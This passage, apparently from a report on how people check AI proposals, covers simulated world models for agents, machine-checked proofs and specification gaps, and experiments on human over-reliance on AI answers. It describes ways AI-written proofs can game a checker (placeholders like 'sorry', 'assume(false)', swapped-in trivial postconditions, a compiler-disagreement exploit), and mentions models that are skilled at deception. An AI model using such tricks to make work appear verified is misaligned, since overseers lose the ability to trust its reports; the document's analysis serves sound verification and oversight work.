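Other researchers use learned world models to help AI agents choose their next action in a browser or other program. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, an early system designed to avoid trial and error on real websites, where actions such as placing an order are hard to undo. At each step, a language model lists possible actions and describes how each would change the page. It then scores each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The system averages several scores for each action, takes the action with the highest average, and repeats the process on the real page that results.

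With the model GPT-4o, WebDreamer raised success rates from 17.6% to 23.6%, from 26% to 37% and from 20.2% to 25% on three benchmarks. When the researchers removed the predictions and had the model score the actions directly, most of the gain disappeared. On the first benchmark, an agent that tried out actions and backtracked scored slightly higher than WebDreamer, at 26.2%, but took more than four times as long. Predicting one step ahead worked best. With two or three steps, the model began to generate actions that were not available on the predicted page.

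Later systems also predict what the screen will look like. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, trained one for Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In one example, an agent that had to add a password to a workbook compared the predicted screens for several clicks and chose "Protect Workbook". Predicted screens raised the task score from 0.456 to 0.472 for an agent using GPT-4o and from 0.390 to 0.419 for one using a smaller model. All four agents tested did worse with both the image and a written description of the change than with the image alone. Guan and colleagues suspect that the description and the image sometimes contradicted each other or that their errors added up.

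These gains could come from the predictions or from the extra effort spent judging the actions. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, separated the two by defining a world model's *decision value*:

decision value = M(judge with predictions) − M(judge without predictions)

Here M is any measure of how well the judge chooses, and the two judges must otherwise have the same training. This is the marginal value of information applied to a simulator. Tang and colleagues trained both judges on recorded phone tasks and measured the probability that an action matching the recorded one scores higher than an action that doesn't. Ranking actions by the agent's own confidence gave .775, and the trained judge without predictions reached about .95. Adding predicted screens changed the trained judge's result by less than .001.

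In 14 unfamiliar Korean-language apps, judges that relied on predicted screens ranked actions less accurately than the agent's own confidence did. Results on a set of simple web tasks were mixed. An agent with a small model succeeded more often with predicted screens (38.9%) than with a trained judge that didn't use them (32.0%). With a larger model, the agent succeeded more often with the trained judge (44.4%) than with predicted screens (40.8%).

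Perhaps the predictions were simply too inaccurate. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, tested this by using dry runs instead. They saved the state of a virtual machine, tried each of three candidate actions, recorded the real screens and restored the saved state. An AI judge could then choose an action after seeing what would actually happen. The researchers also tested the effect of giving the agent a tutorial for the task. These are the success rates for one of their models on 360 everyday computer tasks, with up to 50 actions per task:

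| | Judge sees no future screens | Judge sees the real screens two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No tutorial | 47.4% | 50.6% |
| Tutorial | 57.4% | 57.7% |

The tutorial helped much more than seeing the real future screens, which added almost nothing when a tutorial was also provided. Nguyen and colleagues used another AI model to classify 2,116 failures that occurred even when the real screens were available. Most commonly, agents misjudged whether the task was complete and stopped too early. Judges also kept choosing actions that the screens showed had failed.

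All the agents and judges in this experiment used fairly small models from one family, and the researchers had not trained the judges to interpret future screens. A person might interpret the screens better. But the result shows that even a perfect dry run is of little use to someone who can't recognise a successful outcome.

Simulation may be more useful before a step that can't be undone. In *From Word to World* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in an online-shop environment where checking out ends the task. Agents simulated the checkout and bought the product only if the world model predicted success. With at most two simulated checkouts, success rates rose by 1 to 6 percentage points for six of the seven models, and from 17.7% to 33.3% for the seventh, GPT-4-turbo. Allowing more checks did not always help. With up to 50, GPT-4-turbo's success rate was 25.6%. The researchers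 think repeated checks changed how the agents behaved and made the predictions less reliable.

### Asking simulated people

The reservoir simulator requires an estimate of how well residents will obey the ban, which physics can't supply. A language model can answer as if it were a resident, but its answers may differ from those of real people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested language models that each stood in for a particular person. Across 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, the stand-ins' answers had an average correlation of only .20 with those of the real people. The stand-ins were only modestly more accurate than the underlying language model.

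In the earlier model of ten proposals, a score with a correlation this low added very little. The comparison is loose, because the .20 correlation measures how well the stand-ins matched individual people, not how well they would rank proposals. An average over many stand-ins could be more accurate than any single one, since some of their errors would cancel out.

Errors that all the stand-ins share would remain, however. If the model has a bias *b*, the remaining errors are independent with standard deviation σ, and the selector asks *n* simulated people, the typical error of the average is

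√( b² + σ²/n )

Suppose the model overestimates obedience by 10 percentage points and σ is 40 points. With 100 simulated residents the typical error is 10.8 points, and with 10,000 it is still 10.0. A survey of a few hundred real residents would probably be more accurate.

Simulated people are more useful for raising questions that the selector can check against the plan. A simulated shopkeeper might ask whether the ban applies to car washes. If the plan doesn't answer, that is a flaw whether or not any real shopkeeper would have asked. In Liang and colleagues' study, training with simulated customers also produced a chatbot that served real people better, but the simulated customers only had to want a product with a stated feature.

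### How small errors add up

A world model that predicts several steps ahead bases each prediction on the previous one. If it predicts each step correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent and never corrected, the probability that a run of *n* steps contains no errors is pⁿ. With 98% accuracy per step, 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of 50-step runs are free of errors.

Li and colleagues measured this one-step accuracy for a world model they trained on text-based environments. The last three columns apply the formula to their results.

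| Environment | Accuracy per step | Error-free after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Science experiments | 98.6% | 93% | 87% | 49% |
| Online shop | 79.1% | 31% | 10% | Less than 0.01% |

Many errors do no harm, so the researchers also tested whether simulated runs worked in practice. They recorded the actions agents took inside the world model and repeated them in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these repeated actions by the rate the same agents achieved when they worked in the real environment from the start. The average ratio was 96% for household tasks, 91% for science experiments and 67% for the online shop. In a text adventure, the model predicted only 70.6% of steps exactly, but the ratio was 92%. Exact matching understates accuracy there because different sentences can describe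 the same state.

Some of the online shop's errors occurred because the world model generated products that didn't exist. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%. WebDreamer applies a similar remedy by reading the real page after every action. A selector can do the same with a staged plan by accepting only the first stage and rerunning the simulation from the actual result.

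In a numerical simulator, consistent errors add up faster than random errors of similar size. If the reservoir simulator underestimates use by 5 million litres every week, it is wrong by 100 million after 20 weeks. If its weekly errors are random, with a standard deviation of 5 million, they partly cancel, and the typical error after 20 weeks is 5 × √20, or about 22 million.

### Missing variables and changed behaviour

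The reservoir rule leaves out evaporation. If evaporation takes 5 million litres a week, the town runs out of water in four of the nine cases instead of two. The original table does not show this because the selector varied only inflow and obedience. A proof about the plan would also leave out evaporation if it relied on the same rule.

The description of the starting state can also be incomplete. For example, an agent's view of a room doesn't show whether a closed drawer contains a cup, so it doesn't settle whether the agent would find one there. Li and colleagues gave their world model a full description of the starting state for the household and science tasks, but a selector often lacks one for a real organisation or town.

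A simulator that was accurate can fail when the agents acting in it behave differently. Li and colleagues trained their world model on runs by GPT-4o. In the science environment, the ratio of replayed to real success was 90% for GPT-4o but 70% for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose actions often differed from those in the training examples. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the GPT-4o runs with the same number of runs from four different agents. This raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 49% to 81%, although none of the new runs were its own.

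People can also change their behaviour because of the proposal. If residents hear about the hosepipe ban a week in advance, they may fill their pools before it starts, and a simulator that keeps weekly water use fixed will miss this. A program can also take a different path on the copy than on the real server, because it can read the date, the machine's name or the number of users. The cause may be innocent, such as a setting that turns off emails during tests, but the dry run then gives no evidence about the path taken on the real server.

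### Comparing past predictions with what happened

A selector can check a simulator on past cases. For the reservoir, they start the simulator from the water level at the beginning of an earlier season, give it only the information available at that time, and compare the predicted final level with the actual one. The season must be one that nobody used to build or adjust the simulator. The selector should also compare the simulator's errors with those of a simple guess, such as the average final level in earlier years, because the simulator adds little if the guess is just as accurate.

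The check should cover the spread as well as the central prediction. If the simulator gives a range that should contain the result 90% of the time, about 18 of 20 past seasons should fall inside it. If only 12 do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because correct ranges would do this badly less than once in 1,000 times if the seasons are independent. The check should also look as far ahead as the simulation of the proposal does, since accurate predictions for next week are little evidence that predictions for week 20 will be accurate.

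Past seasons are most informative when their conditions resemble those the proposal would create. Twenty accurate predictions for years without a ban support the simulator's treatment of inflow and ordinary use, but they don't test its assumption about how people respond to a ban.

Even a past ban would not settle that question, because the selector knows only how much water was left with the ban, not how much would have been left without it. The simulator's main result is the difference between these two amounts. The town could check that difference by trying the ban in a few randomly chosen districts for two weeks and comparing their water use with that of the other districts.

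## Requiring a machine-checked proof

A selector who needs a claim about the file function to hold for every path can ask an AI to deliver a proof with its proposal. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for programs with such proofs, divides each program into an implementation (the proposal itself), a specification, and a proof that the implementation meets the specification. A proof checker reads all three and accepts or rejects the proof.

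Lean is a programming language that mathematicians also use to write proofs, which a checker called the kernel verifies. With Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, a tool for Rust programs, the author instead adds hints to the program. The tool converts both into logical formulas, and an automated solver decides whether the formulas hold. This takes less writing, but the selector has to trust a large solver. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, point out that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, while rechecking a Verus result requires Verus. Their company, Asymptotic, makes a verifier based on Lean, so it has an interest in the comparison.

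One of their examples shows how a short argument can cover billions of inputs. A function reverses the digits of a number. It repeatedly takes the last digit of `cur` and adds it to the end of `res`, until `cur` is zero:

| | cur | res |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 123 | 0 |
| After one step | 12 | 3 |
| After two steps | 1 | 32 |
| After three steps | 0 | 321 |

The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is that finishing the reversal from the current pair of numbers gives the right answer. It is true at the start, because nothing has happened yet. Each step keeps it true, because moving one digit is what finishing the reversal would do next. When `cur` reaches zero there is nothing left to move, so `res` must be the right answer. The argument doesn't mention 123 or any other number, so it holds for every input. (A separate rule covers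 reversed numbers that are too large to store.)

An AI model wrote the full proof, which added about 150 lines of Lean. The selector doesn't need to read them, because the kernel would reject the proof if any step didn't follow. This is true whether the author was a careful mathematician or an AI that guessed until something worked. But the selector does have to read the specification, because the kernel can't check that it matches what the selector wants.

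### A specification that an empty list satisfies

Suppose a selector wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that the output must be in order. This Dafny program meets that specification:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is a *postcondition*, a requirement on the output. Here, no item in the result may be greater than a later one. The program always returns an empty list, which has no items out of order, so the proof succeeds.

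The selector therefore has to add the requirement that the output contains the same elements as the input. This requirement is still ambiguous, because a list can contain the same number twice. The table shows which outputs each version of the specification allows for the input [3, 1, 3].

| Output | In order | In order, with the same values | In order, with each value as often as before |
|---|---|---|---|
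| [] | Allowed | Rejected | Rejected |
| [1, 3] | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |
| [3, 1, 3] | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| [1, 3, 3] | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

In Dafny, the extra requirement in the last column is `ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)`. This is enough for plain numbers, but if the program sorts customers by city, the specification still allows customers from the same city to appear in any order. The specification also doesn't limit how long the program takes, so a program that needs a year to sort the list could have a valid proof.

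A selector can make a table like this without understanding any proof, by listing some wrong outputs and checking whether the specification rejects them. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) automated this method in *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems with specifications, code and proofs. They wrote a tool that converted 85% of the postconditions into runnable programs, which they tried on incorrect outputs, and people reviewed the rest. The process exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, about one for every 17 problems, although experts had already reviewed the specifications.

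One of the 60 was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a list, or returns −1 for both if the number is absent. The specification did not require a position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it allowed the answer [−9, −8]. The reference program never returned such an answer, so its proof succeeded without revealing the gap.

### What a proof takes for granted

A specification can also contain *preconditions*, which are assumptions about the input. If the sorting program has the precondition that the list is already in order, it can return the list unchanged and meet every requirement in the table. Contradictory preconditions are worse, because no input can satisfy them. If a program needs to work only for numbers that are both above and below zero, any claim about its output can be proved.

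The proof itself can also have a gap. Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof, and Verus accepts `assume(false)`, after which anything can be proved. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, screened AI-written proofs for these shortcuts and stopped the models from replacing a postcondition with one that is always true. Serbanuta and colleagues required the theorem to match the original byte for byte, so the AI could fill in only the proof.

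In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists the basic assumptions behind a theorem, and most proofs need at most three standard ones. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the list is worth reading. Lean can work out a function's result from its logical definition or by compiling and running it. For one function that cuts a piece out of a text, the definition gave an empty text at astronomically large positions, while the compiled code gave the whole text. Trail of Bits used this disagreement to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the company then "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

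The proof used an option called `native_decide`, which makes Lean rely on the compiler, so the kernel was not at fault. `#print axioms` listed this reliance as a fourth assumption. Lean's developers have since fixed the disagreement.

The kernel can have faults too. According to Lean (2026), version 4.32.1 fixed a fault in July that Patrick Hulin had found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The fault could make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, but only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, where the program already had cruder ways to cheat. Comparator, the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, was not vulnerable. A selector who receives proofs from an AI should use a separate check of this kind rather than rely on a success message from the AI's own session.

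### A true theorem about paths that leaves files exposed

Suppose an AI repairs the file function so that it compares the path with "/safedir/", including the final slash. The selector asks for a proof that the function never opens a file outside the directory, and the AI proves this theorem:

for every path p, if the function opens full(p), then full(p) begins with "/safedir/"

Here full(p) is the path after the function has removed detours such as "..". The theorem is true and easy to prove, because the function makes this comparison before it opens anything. But the theorem covers only the text of the path, and the selector cares about which file is opened. If "/safedir/link" is a link to "/etc/passwd", the function opens the password file.

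A specification about files has to include the links. Let s be the state of the file system, and let target(s, p) be the file that the operating system reaches when it follows p in that state. The requirement becomes:

for every s and p, if the function opens p in state s, then target(s, p) is inside "/safedir"

The repaired function does not meet this requirement, and an attempt to prove that it does would fail on links. A version that follows links before comparing can meet the requirement.

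The theorem still assumes that nothing changes between the comparison and the opening of the file, because it uses a single state s for both. On a shared server, another program might replace a harmless file with a link between the two steps. The selector then has to rule this out some other way or ask for a theorem with two states, one for each step. A reader can notice the single s and raise this question without reading any of the proof.

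### When the AI writes the specification too

An AI's misunderstanding can affect its specification and tests as well as its code. If the specification for the file function required only that the path start with "/safedir", the original, flawed function would have a valid proof.

Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues at Oracle Labs (2025) found a pair of mistakes like this. In *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair*, they had the language model Llama-3.1 405B write specifications for faulty Java methods and then patches to repair them. One method should have changed "mb" to "m2" at the end of a word but did so at the start. The correct repair changes a single search pattern, but the AI got both the patch and its specification wrong. No test in the benchmark distinguished the patch from the correct one, although the input "mb123" would have. If a checker had confirmed that the patch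 met its specification, the selector would have learned only that the two were consistent, not that either was correct.

The paper's specification for another bug has different problems. The method removes leading hyphens from a text, and the bug report was about a crash when the text is missing. The specification assumes that the text is never missing, which excludes the reported case. It also has one rule for texts that begin with "--" and another for texts that begin with "-". The input "--x" falls under both, so the result would have to be both "x" and "-x". No program can do that, so at least an attempt at a proof would fail and draw attention to the contradiction, whereas a specification that demands too little causes no such failure.

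Chandramohan and colleagues conclude that a person must be available to correct the patch or the specification. The selector can make this easier by settling the specification before seeing any code. The selector can also ask for a few concrete consequences, such as what the specification requires for "mb123", because those are easier to judge than a formula.

### How often AI models succeed

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine AI models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages between attempts. Xie and colleagues tested ten models in May 2026, mostly with one attempt, and GPT-5.5 did best. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had run Claude Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark, after translating its specifications and code into Lean. Their agents could submit each proof up to 40 times.

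| Test | Given | To produce | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, at least one of nine models | Specification | Code and proof | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
| Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Description in English | Specification | 57% |
| | Specification and code | Proof | 14% |
| | Description in English | All three | 7% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, Opus 5.5 | Specification and code | Proof | 100% |

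A selector who rejects every program without a proof also rejects good programs that the AI fails to prove. The code in Xie and colleagues' proof task was known to be correct, so this rule would have wrongly rejected 86% of the programs when GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof. On 200 of the problems, GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% with up to ten rounds of corrections, compared with 20.5% in ten separate attempts.

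With Opus 5.5 the false alarms disappeared. It proved all 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. Unlike the May test, this one used a new model, extra attempts and Lean, but Lean was probably not essential. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest proofs, it succeeded on 18 at the first attempt and on 49 within ten. Its training data may have included the published Verus proofs, but there were no Lean proofs to include.

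These programs are small, with a median of 33 lines of code, and the benchmark excludes features such as decimal arithmetic. Their specifications have a median of 26 lines, so a selector who reads the specification instead of the code saves little reading on these problems. They do avoid reading the proof, which has a median of 94 lines.

Writing proofs now seems easier and more reliable than writing specifications. Even Asymptotic's result depends on specifications that nobody fully checked. Tests validated 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications. An AI agent reviewed the others, but for 178 of them the review apparently covered only a sample of 40. The reviews found no errors. Among the successful programs that Bursuc and colleagues inspected by hand, roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poorly translated ones.

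Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that a success rate alone can be misleading. They reran an earlier method for producing verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of simple Python tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked things such as whether the program stops, but not whether it gives the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference.

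The researchers' own system always includes the reference, but 11.5% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on another. Weak or mistaken specifications are the most likely cause, though some of the tests may be wrong.

### Faults around proved programs

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. Some of the bugs could crash servers. According to a blog summary of the paper, two were in the specifications, and by far the largest group came from wrong assumptions about the unproved components that the systems interact with. These bugs appeared in a few hundred lines of connecting code. In a passage that Faria (2017) posted to a mailing list on system safety, the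 researchers write that they also spent more than eight months searching for errors in the proved protocols and found none.

The first AI-built example came in 2026, when ten AI agents wrote a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original data. (A program that returned the data unchanged, without compressing it, would also satisfy this theorem.) *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes how its author had a Claude agent attack the library with more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

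One bug was in the part of the library that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. The largest number it can represent is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and adding 24 wraps around to 23, as an odometer rolls over after its highest reading. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes, but the program could write far more. Every Lean proof about a running program assumes that the runtime works, so this bug was not limited to the compression library.

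The blog post compares these results with a 2011 study of compilers by Yang and colleagues. They found no bugs in the verified optimisation steps of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, but found bugs in its unverified front end, the part that first reads the program.

Together, these searches are good evidence that the proved parts were sound, and they show where a selector should focus the remaining testing: on code that handles outside input, calls the operating system or passes data to the proved core. Sometimes a proof covers only the design and not the program that implements it. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* gives the example of Raft, a method for keeping copies of data in agreement. Raft's formal specification covers the core method but not details such as replacing a failed copy, and programmers still have to write the code by hand or with an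 AI. Antithesis has a commercial interest in this point because it sells testing software, but it is right that proving a design does not prove the program.

### Mathematical proofs written by AI

In mathematics, an AI proposal is often a theorem with an argument for it. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to the company, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that had found the results, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each argument.

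In October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The news site The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that OpenAI warns the results without a formal proof could contain errors. Readers have to check the whole argument in any manuscript that lacks a formal proof.

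Where there is a Lean proof, and it passes the checks on axioms and cheating, it settles that the formal statement follows from Lean's basic assumptions. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. Fermat's Last Theorem is a simple example:

```lean
theorem flt (a b c n : Nat) (hn : n > 2) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This version is false because the natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The correct statement also requires a and b to be positive. The omission does little harm, because no valid proof of the false version exists. An extra condition is more dangerous. If the author adds that a is greater than c, then aⁿ alone is greater than cⁿ, so a theorem that took centuries to prove becomes trivial, and Lean would accept the proof.

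Lean's conventions can also mislead a reader. For natural numbers, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, so "a − b = 0" means that a is at most b, not that they are equal.

According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean, but a person can check the theorem's statement in a minute with school arithmetic. Few research results have statements that are so easy to check. The Next Web reports that the October release includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture for certain geometric objects called CM abelian varieties. Stating this result in Lean takes a long chain of definitions that only a specialist could check, and a mistake in any of them can change the theorem. Even if the statement is faithful, the specialist still has to judge whether the result is new and whether the manuscript makes claims that the formal proof doesn't cover.

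### Proving claims about effects in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes using proofs to limit the harm an AI system does in the world. The approach needs a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification *relative to the world model*.

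The last phrase matters because the proof inherits the model's errors. Suppose the proof shows that the probability of harm in the model is at most ε, and that this probability differs from the real one by at most δ. Then

real probability of harm ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the guarantee is about 1%, and a better proof would hardly improve it. The proof can't supply δ, which has to come from comparing the model's predictions with what happened.

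Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that this gap will defeat the approach for most serious threats in the near term. Proofs are about symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check its software for internal faults, but had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk, according to one analysis, so perfect software would only reduce a 50% failure rate to about 40%.

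Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the necessary models or supply them with data. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, one would have to simulate its effects on human bodies over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Measuring the starting state is just as hard, since scientists needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map one-millionth of a human brain. Even with a proof, the owner of a DNA synthesizer would have to establish that the machine matches the one the proof describes and has no hidden defects or alterations. A person using a chatbot over the internet has no way to check the machine it runs on.

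A critical reply to the essay argues that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the researchers made. One of their examples was a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and they did not propose to prove arbitrary DNA harmless. The proof about the synthesizer would not require simulating bodies. Dickson also writes as if the aim were a failure rate of zero, although he quotes Dalrymple and colleagues as aiming to keep risk "below a conservatively specified bound".

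The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson accepts that AI will get better at finding proofs but expects it to help little with models and specifications until it far exceeds human experts. The 2026 benchmark results fit his prediction about proofs, since AI now finds them cheaply for small programs, but don't test his prediction about models and specifications. Supporters could fairly reply that such proofs are rare today mostly because they used to take so much human labour.

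The reply seems right about the narrower claims, which avoid most of the difficulty of modelling biology. A synthesizer with such a proof would still need a list of forbidden sequences, just as the file function needed a definition of "inside". The proof would hold for every sequence on the list, but the machine could still make a dangerous one that nobody had thought to list.

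## Presenting findings so that a person can use them

CriticGPT was right that the file function would open files in a neighbouring directory. The finding helps only if the selector reads it, understands why the directory's name matters, and rejects or repairs the code. A selector can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good proposal because a false alarm sounded convincing. The way a tool presents its findings affects how likely both mistakes are.

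### What simply trusting the AI would achieve

A selector who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, with no effort. If accuracy is all that matters, checking the answers is worthwhile only if it raises the selector's accuracy above 90%.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 90 right. A person checks every answer and overturns 8 of the 10 errors, but also 5% of the 90 correct answers, or 4.5 on average. The average score is then 90 + 8 − 4.5 = 93.5. Another 3.5 wrong reversals would erase the gain. If the person overturned the same 8 errors but 10% of the correct answers, the score would average 89, which is worse than not checking.

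More generally, let A be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and r the share of its correct answers that the person overturns. Then

person's accuracy = A + c(1 − A) − rA

This is higher than A only if r is below c(1 − A)/A. For a person who corrects 80% of the errors, the limits are:

| AI's accuracy | Wrong reversals that cancel the gain |
|---|---|
| 75% | 26.7% of correct answers |
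| 90% | 8.9% |
| 99% | 0.8% |

So a person whose checking improves a mediocre AI's answers can make a better AI's answers worse. But that calculation gives both mistakes equal weight. If accepting an error is ten times as harmful as overturning a correct answer, checking helps overall as long as the person overturns fewer than ten correct answers for each error they catch.

### Two experiments on questioning an AI's answers

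In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) compared people with this baseline. In their first study, 192 people each answered four hard questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that a language model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

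Participants first gave their own answer as a probability. They then chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again, without using the internet. The instructions said that the model was usually but not always right, and suggested ways to question it, such as asking about single facts or restarting the conversation to see whether its answer changed. Before the chat, half the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

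People answered 55% of the questions correctly by themselves and 71% after the chat. The model's own score was 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. They were right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, or 37.5%. Given the overall score, they must have been right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. Per 100 questions, they avoided about 9 of the model's errors but got about 13 questions wrong that it had answered correctly.

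Even the 72 successes overstate how well people detected errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the chat. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. The other 12 included slips and cases where the participant had learned nothing useful. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

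In the second study, 106 freelancers had more time, better pay and access to the internet. Each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means.

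People with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, which could easily be chance. The list also made no significant difference when GPT-4 was wrong. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58.3%. The group is too small to show that people research better without an AI's answer, but its scores suggest that seeing one can help poor researchers and hold back good ones.

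Doing research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so a person who looks them up will mostly find support. The bias persisted in the later part of the study, even though participants earned $15 for each correct answer.

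These results seem to conflict with a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, conversations leading to correct answers were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person compared with 5.6 for wrong answers. A replication showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered directly when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because long conversations may also indicate hard questions.

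The proposed strategy can work even if the person can't judge arguments. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers and accepts the model's answers for the rest. If the model is right 75% of the time, both on the questions the person can answer and on the others, the person scores 20 + 0.75 × 80 = 80%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same knowledge raises the score by only one point, to 96%. The advantage comes from facts that the person knows and the model gets wrong, so it shrinks as models become more accurate. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on questions about a long text, so the earlier success on such questions needs another explanation.

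### Recording the person's own view first

A selector can write down a judgment before opening the tool's report. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which this step reduced *over-reliance* (accepting an AI's output when it is wrong). The step is not enough by itself, since everyone in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies recorded an estimate first and many still made errors by following the model. But most of those estimates were close to guesses, and a selector who knows the subject would have a firmer view to compare with the report.

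A selector who writes down their first view can also count, once the truth about past proposals is known, how often the tool moved them from wrong to right and how often from right to wrong. If moves from right to wrong are more common, they should change how they use the tool.

### Showing the evidence before the verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's report help people. The fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and rated sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Its ratings of 1,918 sentences were 87.7% accurate. People without help were 75.1% accurate individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

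The researchers therefore asked people only about the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. Its accuracy on these sentences was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for people's majority vote, so people had many errors to fix and relatively few correct ratings to overturn. Using the majority vote for these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Overall accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people could see the search results and quotations but not the fact-checker's reasoning or rating. This evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing the fact-checker's explanation, confidence and rating led people to over-rely on it. As the raters gained practice, however, even the evidence alone stopped helping, and the reports that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. A format that suits beginners may therefore need retesting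 after a few months.

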